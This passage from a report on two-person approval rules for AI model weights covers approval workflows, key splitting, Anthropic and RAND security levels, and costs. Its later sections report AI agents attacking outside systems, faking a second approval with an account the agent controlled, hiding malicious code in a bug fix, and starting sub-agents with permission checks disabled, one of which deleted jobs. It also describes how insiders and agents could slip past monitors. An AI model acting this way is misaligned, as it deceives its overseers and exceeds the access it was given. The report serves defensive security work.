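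If the allegations are right, the attacker came close to succeeding even though the second person was fully qualified, because he attacked that person first. A two-person rule assumes that the insider would rather not use violence, or could not win quickly if he did. In this case the captain survived and other people were close enough to help. A third pilot on every flight would make such an attack harder, but an analyst told the Khaleej Times that extra pilots are expensive and airlines already struggle to recruit enough.

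### How well this carries over to guarding secrets

A thief's request is likely to be harder to catch than a nurse's mistake. Both nurses accept the same standard for a correct dose, and the one who made the mistake will welcome the correction. A thief chooses a request that looks legitimate and prepares an answer in case the approver questions it. The hospital results therefore probably overstate how many malicious requests an approver would notice.

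But they leave out deterrence. The prospect of a check cannot discourage a nurse from misreading a weight, because she doesn't know she is making a mistake, but a thief may give up if there is a modest chance of exposure. A check that catches few errors could therefore still prevent many thefts, especially if the thief needs many approvals. Suppose approvers properly examine only 10% of requests, chosen unpredictably, and always recognize a malicious one when they do. They would catch only a tenth of isolated errors. A thief who needed 20 approvals would have about a 12% chance of getting them all (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A thief who needed only one would have a 90% chance, so approvers should check the largest transfers much more carefully than the rest.

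The bribery and lying experiments have the opposite limitation. They give participants a partner who shares in the profit, whereas a thief at work has to find one and risks being reported each time he asks. The participants also risk very little, while someone who helps to steal classified files risks prison. Both differences suggest that the experiments exaggerate how readily colleagues would collude. The experiments are more informative about what may happen once two people both stand to gain from breaking the rule, as the officers who shared test answers at Malmstrom did.

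Theft is rarer than the problems checkers looked for in any of these settings. Nurses in the early comparison made roughly one error in every 300 to 500 medications, so most of them had probably seen a serious mistake. Someone who approves access to secrets might handle thousands of requests without seeing a malicious one, which makes it hard to stay alert. The organization also can't use real thefts to measure how often the approver catches them, because there are too few.

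An organization could borrow the method of the opioid simulation and plant requests that approvers ought to refuse. It would need to plant enough of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. If approvers caught 12 of 20, the estimated rate would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%. The planted requests would also have to resemble what a competent thief would submit, because approvers who learn to spot crude tests may do no better against a careful thief.

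## How would a two-person rule on model weights work?

A two-person rule on model weights would work mostly through software, with a second person approving access. Two people would have to be physically together only in a few places, such as server rooms.

The nuclear rule can require constant presence because warheads are in storage most of the time. Model weights are useful only while they are loaded on running machines. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reports OpenAI's view that models must be accessible online to be useful, which also exposes them to attack. Constant presence would be impossible for weights because a popular model runs on many servers at once, and researchers and automated jobs use its weights every day to test it, retrain it and save new versions.

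A thief can also copy weights without anyone missing them, as John Walker did with the Navy's key lists. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), puts the size of some frontier models at a terabyte or more. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link can move a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

The form of the rule therefore has to depend on what someone is doing with the weights. This is one way to divide it up, based partly on the report's recommendations:

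| Contact with the weights | Who does it | Form of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts to the model | Customers, employees, automated jobs | No approval for each prompt, but two people approve the software that answers |
| Experiments through a limited interface | Researchers | A second person approves temporary access |
| Running any code with direct access | A few researchers | Two people present, on an isolated network |
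| Making a full copy | Very few engineers | Several people approve each copy |
| Repairing the servers | Technicians | Two people present, with other racks locked |

For a system meant to resist insiders, Nevo and colleagues also suggest limiting how many people have each kind of access. At most 100 could run their own code with restricted output, 50 could use the isolated network, and 20 could make copies. A senior executive, such as the head of information security, would have to be among those who approve each full copy.

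### A request, step by step

Suppose a researcher named Ana wants to measure how parts of an unreleased model respond to a set of prompts. She starts with no access to its weights. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes how Google limits its engineers' access and gives an example in which nobody has permanent permission to read highly sensitive data. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends the same design for AI developers: an employee asks a coworker for time-limited access and gives a business reason. If someone steals Ana's password while she has no access, the thief still has to make a request that another person will see.

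Ana's request lists the model version, the operation she wants to run, the machine, the time she needs and a research ticket number. Barrett and colleagues prefer a ticket number to a written explanation because software can check it. For example, when Google's support staff open a customer's payment details, they can link the access to a case number, and a program can then check that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. For Ana, the program would check that the ticket is assigned to her and concerns this model. The check would add little protection if she could open the ticket herself, so someone else should have to open it.

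The system then needs a second person to approve the request. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes a simple method for Google Cloud. The tool lists other users eligible for the same role on the same resource, and the requester chooses one. It then creates a signed token containing both names, the role, the resource, the reason and an expiry time. Neither person can change these details without invalidating the signature.

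Letting the requester choose the approver is a weakness when the target is as valuable as model weights, because an insider with one accomplice would choose the accomplice. If the system picked at random from 20 qualified people, the accomplice would get a given request only 5% of the time. But an insider who could withdraw and resubmit the request would have a better than even chance of reaching the accomplice within 14 attempts, so the system should send a resubmitted request to the same approver.

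If the system picks Ben, he should check the request independently, as in a good hospital double-check, and make sure it came from Ana. Barrett and colleagues point out that everyone in a large company tends to use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several. The attacker could then make the request from Ana's machine and approve it from Ben's. As a defense, Barrett and colleagues describe having the requester confirm risky operations on a separate, hardened phone. This wouldn't stop a malicious insider, who would confirm her own request, so they suggest using it together with a second person's approval.

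Ana's access begins when Ben approves it and ends automatically, say after four hours. Expiry prevents old permissions from piling up, but copying the file could take only 13 minutes. Ben should therefore approve a narrow operation rather than the ability to read the weights. For example, Ana's interface might accept prompts and return only the measurements she needs. Barrett and colleagues note that an approver can be much more confident about what he is authorizing when the interface does only a few well-defined things.

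Researchers would find this restrictive. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings gives users full access to the weights. One of their alternatives lets approved researchers run any code but limits how much data each can take out, for example to one gigabyte a month. A thief might compress a one-terabyte model from 16 bits per weight to four and still have a useful model of 250 gigabytes. At that limit, one researcher would need almost 21 years to remove it, and two working together would need more than ten. Output limits therefore protect against collusion, which a two-person rule cannot do directly. The limits need a wide margin, though, because part of a model may be useful and better compression may appear.

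Finally, the system records the request, the approval and what Ana did. Nevo and colleagues recommend a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. At a higher security level, RAND's report calls for hardware to enforce this by sending the records over a one-way link to a separate network. NIST also has a control that requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records. Ana and Ben must not be those two people, or they could steal the weights together and erase the evidence.

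The log is useful only if it records specific actions. An entry showing that Ana opened a command-line session reveals almost nothing about what she did in it. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record such sessions. If she can use only a narrow interface, the log can list each operation. Google splits log review between teammates, who know what a colleague's work normally requires, and a central security team, which can spot an attack that spreads across several teams.

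### Closing the bypasses

An organization can comply with NIST's dual authorization control and still leave the weights exposed, because the organization itself decides which commands need two people (see the copy of the control at myctrl.tools). A developer could list only "deleting weights" and let one person copy them. The list should also include copying the weights and every other action that could lead to a copy.

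**Code changes.** Ana may not need access to the weights if she can change a program that already has it. A few extra lines in the software that answers customers could send the weights out a little at a time. Those lines might not look suspicious. Nevo and colleagues give the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position, which someone could call enough times to get the whole model.

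They therefore want at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, with no "force submit" button and no way to edit the files directly. A developer can also enforce this when a program starts. Google's internal system for running software checks that code meets standards for review and change management before letting it access user data. According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, this makes it harder for an employee acting alone, or someone with a stolen account, to use a program to get at the data. The same check could stop unreviewed code from starting on any machine that holds weights.

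RAND's report adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours before a change to the weight interface takes effect. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. The delay gives other employees a chance to notice and block the change. Reviewers may still miss a leak that a skilled programmer has hidden, so the output limits remain necessary.

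**Cloud administrators.** Most approval systems have an administrator who can change their settings. On Google Cloud, a *lien* blocks anyone from deleting a project, but certain project owners can remove the lien and then delete the project. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* explains how to require several people's approval to remove a lien from a project that holds backups. An administrator could attack a weight-access system in a similar way, by giving herself permission to read the file, adding an accomplice to the list of approvers, or resetting Ben's login and approving her own request as him.

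The two-person rule must cover changes to accounts, permissions and the rule itself. If a cloud company runs the servers, its administrators need the same restrictions, unless encryption keeps them from reading the weights.

**Backups and forgotten copies.** Joshua Schulte took the CIA's hacking tools from backup files, and an AI developer has many similar copies to protect. Training produces a series of saved versions, and engineers may make compressed versions that run faster. Nevo and colleagues note that researchers may also have copied weights to other servers for convenience, where nobody tracks them. For a basic level of security, they recommend that the developer either prevent unauthorized copies or regularly search the network for them. For the level meant to resist insiders, they recommend keeping all the weights in a few central places where employees can't make another copy on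 their own. Restoring a backup should require the same approval as copying the live model.

A technician with physical access to a server can remove a disk or attach a device without going through the approval software. Encrypting the disks makes a stolen one useless without the key, but a running server has to decrypt the weights to use them. For the fourth of its five security levels, RAND's report recommends guards and digital systems that stop any individual or pair from reaching the machines without further approval. It also recommends banning phones, laptops and USB sticks near them. At the fifth level, nobody may interact with the system alone. The developer should also lock the server racks, which three of the NSA sites audited in 2016 had failed to do.

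**Emergency access.** If the approval system breaks, perhaps because a faulty update locks everyone out, engineers need an emergency way around it. Google calls this *breakglass*, after the fire alarms behind glass. Barrett and colleagues would restrict it to the team responsible for keeping services running, monitor every use, and test it regularly. For Google's network controls, that team would have to use it from specific rooms with extra physical security.

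NIST allows emergency accounts to bypass normal authorization, and has a control that disables or removes them automatically after a set time. It warns against confusing these with "accounts of last resort", which stay available indefinitely and would give an insider a permanent way in.

NIST's advice on emergencies has also changed. In the older wording, reproduced in Tenable's *AC-3(2)*, organizations do not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Under the current text, they only have to consider the risk of requiring it in such cases. The newer wording suits model weights better, because hardly any emergency requires someone to export them. An engineer dealing with an outage may need to restart servers or undo a software change. If a model is behaving dangerously, one person should be able to shut it down immediately. A developer can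 allow all of this and still require two people to copy the weights.

### Splitting the key

Approval software protects the weights only if nobody can get around it. Encryption adds a barrier that an administrator can't simply switch off. In the strongest form of the rule, the developer stores the weights only in encrypted form, and a quorum of keyholders has to release the key. They release it only to approved software on verified hardware, as follows:

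1. Two people review the software that will run the model, and the developer signs the finished program.
2. A server starts the program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its administrator, is not supposed to be able to read.
3. The hardware produces a signed statement that identifies both itself and the program.
4. Each keyholder checks the statement and decides whether to contribute a share of the key.
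5. The shares travel in encrypted form to the protected area. Once enough have arrived, the program there reconstructs the key and decrypts the weights.
6. The program answers prompts, but has no function that exports the weights or the key.

RAND's report describes a similar environment that runs only audited, signed code and outputs only the model's responses. In its version, the environment generates the key and keeps it permanently. A quorum is useful when the developer has to start the model on new machines that don't yet have the key.

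Here is a small example of Shamir's method with five keyholders, any three of whom can release the key. A real key is an enormous number, but let this one be 42. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The developer picks two random numbers, here 17 and 5, and forms the polynomial

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x² (mod 101).

Each keyholder gets one value:

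| Keyholder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 96 | 37 | 89 | 50 |

Keyholder 3, for instance, gets 42 + 51 + 45 = 138, which leaves a remainder of 37. The first three keyholders can recover the key by calculating

3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59,

which is equivalent to 42 modulo 101. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. If only keyholders 1 and 2 conspire, all they can work out is that the key equals the third share plus 5. The third share could be any number from 0 to 100, so the key could be too, and they have learned nothing.

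The choice of three out of five is a compromise between security and availability. Suppose that each keyholder can respond within an hour 90% of the time, and that each share has a 1% chance of falling into a thief's hands. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the five people are independent:

| Quorum | Key available within an hour | Chance that a thief gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
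| 2 of 2 | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | about 1 in 100,000 |

Requiring three of five keyholders works better than requiring two of two on both measures. But five people on one team, with the same manager and the same kind of laptop, are far from independent, so a developer would do better to choose keyholders from different departments and offices.

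There are also ways around the quorum. Three dishonest keyholders could combine their shares on a laptop, reconstruct the key and decrypt a stolen copy of the file. To prevent this, the developer can put each share in a hardware device that releases it only to a verified machine. The hardware should also generate the key, so that the person who creates the shares never sees the complete key. Anyone holding a spare key for emergencies could bypass the quorum. RAND's report rules out any alternative means of recovery at its fifth level, so the developer would lose the weights if three of the five keyholders lost their shares.

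Keyholders also can't respond every time one of thousands of servers restarts. They would probably approve a software version and a group of machines, and those machines could then obtain the key automatically until the approval expired. The quorum would meet when the developer released new software or opened a new data center, while Ana's daily experiments would still depend on Ben.

In its 2024 report, RAND described confidential computing on AI chips, the technology behind these protected areas, as nascent and possibly not ready for production use. The versions then available did not protect against physical attacks, so the developer would still have needed guards and two people in the server room. RAND also proposed devices that would hold the weights permanently and let people run or fine-tune the model but never export it. It knew of no existing implementation.

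### Who can be the second person?

The Air Force requires each member of a nuclear team to be able to recognize an incorrect act. For weights, this means Ben must understand what Ana's code will do and how much data can leave the machine. The system can show him the actual commands, the destination and the maximum size of the output, so that he doesn't have to rely on Ana's summary. If she asks to join a group with broad access, even an expert can't tell what she will do with that access.

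The military keeps people who know how to defeat a weapon's safeguards off its two-person teams. An AI developer can hardly do the same, because the security engineers who know how to smuggle weights out are also the people most likely to spot an attempt. It could instead let these engineers approve requests for access to the weights but give them no access of their own.

Ben must also be free to refuse. Barrett and colleagues observe that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterward, or having someone independent audit some or all approvals. They write that the system is "of little value" if people can't say no. For weights, the simplest precaution is for the software to check the organization chart and never send a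 request to anyone who reports directly or indirectly to the requester.

Ana's teammates usually understand her work best, but they may also be her friends, which could make them less independent. For routine experiments, a teammate's approval followed by an occasional audit is probably enough. Copying the full weights is rare and much more dangerous, so it makes sense to require approval from both a teammate and someone in another department.

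The second approver must also be a different person, which software cannot easily verify. Google's approval feature for its Workspace office software is available to customers with multiple "super admin" accounts, according to IT Brew's *Google offers multi-party approval option for vault-like admin actions* (2024). An administrator at a small firm with two such accounts could presumably approve his own request. Shared accounts cause the same problem, and NIST warns that they reduce accountability. The developer should link every account to a named employee and treat all of one employee's accounts as a single approver. Each person also needs a physical security key, and Nevo and colleagues suggest asking for it again after as little as a minute. This works only if employees unplug their keys when they leave their desks.

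### Requests from AI agents

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, may request access to weights, for instance to run an experiment overnight. A human still needs to approve the request. Using another copy of the same model as the second approver would be much like using a second account belonging to the same person, because an instruction or flaw that misled one copy would probably mislead the other. A different model would be more independent, but it might still share weaknesses with the first, and someone who controlled the servers could tamper with both. A person who approves the request also takes responsibility for it in a way that an agent cannot.

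Agents have already caused enough trouble to justify this. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for certain runs, including those that could execute code. It now requires stronger isolation for workloads that run code written by models, SecurityWeek reports. An agent that can write code and run it beside the weights can bypass the two-person rule, just as Ana could if nobody reviewed her changes.

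AI models can help handle access requests. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a tool in which GPT-4 suggests a suitably narrow role for an employee who needs access to something. A human makes the request, and other people approve it if the role requires approval. A model could also screen requests and flag suspicious ones. If it can only object, its mistakes cause delays, but if it can approve a request on its own, one person with access to the weights may need only to deceive the model.

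## What have AI developers, standards bodies and governments adopted?

In July 2023, Anthropic called "two-party control" necessary for securing advanced AI systems. Since May 2025 it has reported that employees need a second person's authorization to access its model weights. The evidence for this is Anthropic's own account, and the company says its protections are not meant to stop insiders who already have access to the weights or can request it. None of the documents cited here shows whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI requires a second approver, so the public record of adoption mostly concerns Anthropic.

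In its 2023 post, Anthropic wanted two-party control on every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, which is much broader than access to the weights. It argued that even new AI companies without large budgets could manage this. It also suggested that governments make the practice a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. Anthropic described its own controls only as in progress. Its later documents are more definite about the weights:

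| Date | What Anthropic wrote | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Two-party control is "necessary" | Recommendation, with its own controls in progress |
| October 2024 | Access will require a hardware device, a justification and an employee's approval | Non-binding plan |
| May 2025 | A second party authorizes each request for access to weights | Self-reported practice |
| February 2026 | A second employee approves requests for weights and other sensitive resources | Self-reported practice, with some details redacted |
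| August 2026 | Two-party approval for weights is one of ten listed controls | Self-reported practice, with caveats on six of the ten redacted |

The October 2024 plan appears in the history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more capable. Anthropic planned to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights", so that no employee could read them at will, and to give researchers tools that work without direct access.

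Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the system in operation. An employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification, and gets a second party's authorization at the time of the request. Access then expires automatically. Ana's request for access to an unreleased model would go through much the same steps. But Anthropic's public description does not cover who chooses the approver, whether an employee can approve a request from their own manager, or how much of the planned work the approver sees. If requesters can choose the approver, an insider with one accomplice could name the accomplice. Anthropic may have covered these details in the passage it redacted in February 2026.

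In the same 2025 document, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Some therefore existed, but Anthropic did not say whether any affected the two-party rule. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, it required additional reviews of some changes and used its Claude models to help review routine ones. The RAND report on securing weights is stricter and calls for at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code.

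### Which insiders are in scope?

Anthropic applies a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. It first used them in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. The security half of ASL-3 is meant to protect the models' weights against "most attackers", including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and some of Anthropic's own employees.

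Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government, willingly or under pressure. That day, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which it called a minor revision.

The change is larger than it sounds, because Anthropic defines sophistication by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. All other insiders are basic. Ana would count as sophisticated as soon as she could request four hours with the model, even if she knew nothing about evading security.

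Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers basic insiders, who cannot submit a request for a second person to approve, but excludes the people who can. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim to be highly protected against an authorized insider who steals alone, the person a two-person rule is best suited to stop. The rule could still work against such a thief, because the second approver might well refuse a strange request.

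Anthropic wrote in 2025 that peer review makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. This review would also hinder a basic insider who borrowed a colleague's laptop and security key, since someone else would still have to approve her request.

Anthropic kept the exclusion in 2026. In a February risk report, it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable government hackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In another risk report on August 14, Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that bar, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document on ai.rud.is.

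Anthropic also rewrote the policy itself in February 2026. Earlier editions defined ASL-3 partly by lists of required controls. The company came to consider these lists too rigid, and the new edition relies on overall goals instead. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic promises that its protections will be at least as rigorous as they were in February, but says specific tools and methods may change. It could therefore replace the second approver with another measure it judged equally strong without breaking this promise.

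### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for weight security comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a developer at each level should be able to withstand:

| Level | Attackers the developer should withstand |
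|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

RAND's recommendations include requiring more than one person to approve copying the weights by SL3, the security level meant to resist insiders. At SL4 and SL5, RAND extends the rule to accessing the machines that hold the weights.

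Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names and both cover organized criminals, but they differ on insiders. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, summarizes SL3 as covering advanced cybercrime groups or insider threats. ASL-3 leaves out every insider who can get near the weights, so a company could meet it without having reached SL3.

Anthropic's current policy presents a higher level, SL4, as a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company made this change because it believed some of its earlier commitments made sense only if its competitors matched them, and adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the recommendation covers insiders up to and including the chief executive. If a developer applied that to access,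 a chief executive would need somebody else's approval to get a copy of the weights, unlike the president ordering a nuclear launch. The approver would also need some protection against being fired for refusing.

Researchers have since begun to turn the highest level into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* argues that AI data centers need their own security standards, which should limit how much they slow researchers down and change as the technology does. RAND has extended its five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. It considers these insights much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Requiring a second person to approve access to files does not protect what engineers remember about how the company trained the model.

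Other standards leave more to the developer. A RAND table of security controls for AI includes encrypting the weights and restricting access to them by role and privilege, but a developer could do both and still let one engineer with the right role copy the weights. NIST's dual authorization control lets the organization decide which actions need two people's approval.

### What changed in 2026

The best evidence about who could reach Anthropic's weights in 2026 is the list of security improvements in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31. Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden its defenses in April. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The improvements include "reducing human and automated accounts with standing access"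 to systems that contain weights or customer data. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

So some accounts still had standing access to those systems in the spring of 2026, almost three years after Anthropic recommended that nobody should have any. Some of them may have had access only to customer data, or to systems that hold weights but not to the weights themselves. But anyone whose account can read the weights at any time can do so without a second person's approval. Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts with standing access before or after the reduction. Without both numbers, it is hard to judge the reduction, as it was with the one the NSA reported after 2013.

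The August post followed several incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's response mainly concerns the models. It moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape. It does not mention a second approver in the post, which is reasonable because the incidents took place in other organizations' test environments and nobody had asked for access to weights.

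OpenAI's published changes have a similar emphasis. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that OpenAI set out plans in August to improve security around its models, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for code written by models, which limits where that code can run but not which employees can copy weights. OpenAI had earlier described a tool that sends employees' access requests to human approvers when the role requires it. This practice is also self-reported.

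Anthropic's longer-term plans matter more for the physical side of the rule. It is building its own data centers, and on October 19, 2026 it added goals for their physical security to its roadmap. It aims to make a strong majority of the listed improvements by July 1, 2027. Until now, much of its physical security has depended on other companies. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds, and in 2025 it wrote that its partners must have equivalent protections, including code review by more than one person and approval for access to model deployments. It did not publish evidence that they comply.

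Anthropic has also tested working on isolated networks, which RAND's report proposes for researchers who need direct access to weights. In May 2026 Anthropic was skeptical that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slows people down, and planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on giving the prototypes physical security to match.

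Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but it gives the full version to all full-time employees. This helps employees notice when the company falls short of its goals. It also means an insider may know more than an outsider about the gaps in the defenses.

### Approvals and AI agents

In July 2026 an AI agent faked a second person's approval. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking abilities, and had removed their usual safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, according to ai.rud.is, the agent mistakenly targeted an open-source software project and registered accounts under false pretenses. It hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix, submitted the change from one account, and used another account it controlled to make the change look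 approved.

The attack works on any system that counts accounts instead of people. It should be harder to carry out on a company's internal system than on this project, which was public, so anyone could open an account.

People also approve agents' actions carelessly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually asks a human before it runs a command that the user has not already allowed. Anthropic wrote in its February risk report that this review seems weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought reviewers probably stop being careful because almost none of the commands they see are malicious. Most users also approved code changes automatically. This is some of the most direct evidence on how approvers at an AI company behave. Requests for weights should be much rarer than commands from a coding agent, so their approvers should have a better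 chance of staying alert.

Anthropic uses monitoring to catch some of what people miss. In February, a supervising model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands on the machines of more than 90% of employees. In a pilot test, it caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was checking all the output of some common agents but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models used tools. If sampling is random, an agent that took 100 harmful actions in that traffic would have about an 18% chance of at least one being checked (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

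In a 2026 failure at Anthropic, AI agents acted with neither an approver nor a monitor. An employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led it to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, and might not have noticed if the agent had copied something instead. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It says that new controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks.

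### Has anyone checked?

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that third parties had audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also holds several general security certifications that require audits, and hires outside experts to simulate attacks. But it did not publish any findings about the two-party rule from these audits or simulated attacks, so the only account of how the rule operates is the company's own.

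In the most informative outside test in these documents, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has fixed some of them. These documents include no similar test of the approval system.

A failure in another ASL-3 protection shows why such a test would be useful. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, its main defense against misuse was a set of classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic from then until April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned them off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic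 later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. To its credit, the company disclosed the failure itself, but it had published its February 2026 risk report while the classifiers were off for those contractors.

Anthropic also took about three months to notice the first of its models' break-ins, which happened in April 2026, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. It started reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Both cases show that a company can sincerely report a protection without knowing where it has stopped working, though neither shows that the two-party rule failed. The NSA similarly reported initiatives as complete that auditors later found were not.

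An auditor could test the rule with fairly little work. The storage system should keep its own record of every time someone reads the weights, and the auditor could check whether each read had a matching approval from a different person. If all 300 reads in a random sample had approval, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all reads lacked it. The auditor would also need a list of every copy of the weights and every account with standing access, because those are the most likely ways around the rule.

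Anthropic has taken some steps that could allow such a check. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition, has a section on external review. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support them. These evaluators would be well placed to inspect the approval records if their access covers security as well as the models.

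### What could the law require?

A government could explicitly require a two-person rule, as Anthropic proposed for public contracts in 2023, and an auditor could then check for a second approver. If a law instead required only adequate security for weights and let developers choose the measures, a developer might comply with encryption, role-based access and monitoring while still letting one engineer copy the weights alone. Requiring developers to keep their published promises would add little in Anthropic's case, because the company promises a level of protection and reserves the right to change the measures it uses.

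It is unclear whether any AI developer is legally required to have a second approver. The most likely sources of such a duty are the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but the documents cited here don't establish whether any of the three specifies a two-person rule or asks only for adequate security.

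## What does the rule cost, and when is the cost worth bearing for model weights?

Unless a law requires a second approver for access to model weights, an AI developer has to decide whether one is worth the cost. The sources cited here contain few figures on what two-person rules cost, so the example below uses mostly invented numbers. In it, the rule costs $2.7 million a year and roughly halves the chance that an insider steals the weights. An ordinary cost-benefit test would favor the rule if the average theft did more than about $530 million of harm. A test from British safety law, which gives more weight to precautions, could lower that threshold to about $53 million.

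### What two-person rules have cost

In a July 2013 talk at Aspen, transcribed as *Clear and Present Danger*, Keith Alexander said of the NSA's new two-person rules and limits on removable media, "This makes our job more difficult." He later said that system administrators need removable media for their work, and that this made the job "twice as hard". He wasn't reporting a measurement and was discussing several restrictions at once, so neither remark shows how much harder the two-person rule alone made the work. He gave no figure in money or staff. Schneier called two-person control "an effective, if expensive, security measure", and one the NSA could easily introduce while it worked out what else it had to do.

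The rule costs the most, relative to existing staff, at sites with few people. CBS News quotes Alexander as saying that some NSA sites are small and "you only have one system administrator". Such a site has to hire another administrator, bring one in whenever a task needs two, or let someone take part remotely. A site with ten administrators may be able to form pairs without hiring anyone. If 1% of the NSA's 15,000 sites had needed one more administrator, the agency would have had to add 150 people to the 1,000 or so it already had. That same summer, Alexander planned to cut the number of administrators by 90%.

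An organization can avoid hiring the second person, but then some of the checks don't happen. In 2021, the NSA's Office of Inspector General found too few people for consistent two-person checks in a targeting system, which selects the collection sites that should look for a given phone number or other identifier. The NSA also lacked some information about the sites and had no tool for systematically reviewing all the system's settings. The inspectors concluded that the deficiencies they found made the NSA more likely to send an identifier to a location where its legal authorities prohibited this. Their public summary doesn't give the number of missing staff.

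Missile crews show how many people constant presence can require. Filling one seat in a Minuteman launch control center around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five people if each works 1,800 hours, so the second seats in a squadron's five centers take about 24 officers. If the 150 launch officers at Minot in 2013 all served in pairs, 75 of them were there to fill a second seat. This count overstates the staff needed for the rule, because even without it the Air Force might want a second officer there so that one could sleep.

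Most requests for model weights need only a few minutes of an approver's time, so an AI developer's costs would look quite different.

### Staff time, waiting, lockouts and goodwill

Suppose a developer handles 20,000 requests a year for access to its weights. Each takes an approver 10 minutes to review and keeps the requester waiting for 30 minutes, and an hour of either person's time costs $200. All these numbers are illustrative. The yearly cost is

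20,000 × (10 + 30)/60 × $200 ≈ $2.7 million.

Only about $0.7 million of this is the approvers' time, which comes to 3,333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. The other $2 million is the requesters' time, assuming they can do nothing useful while they wait. Many could do other work, which would make the rule much cheaper. But if a researcher needs an approver who is asleep in another country, a 10-minute review might delay an experiment until the next day.

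Hiring more approvers can therefore save money. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and each approver has a separate line, the average wait before a review starts is

r × u / (1 − u),

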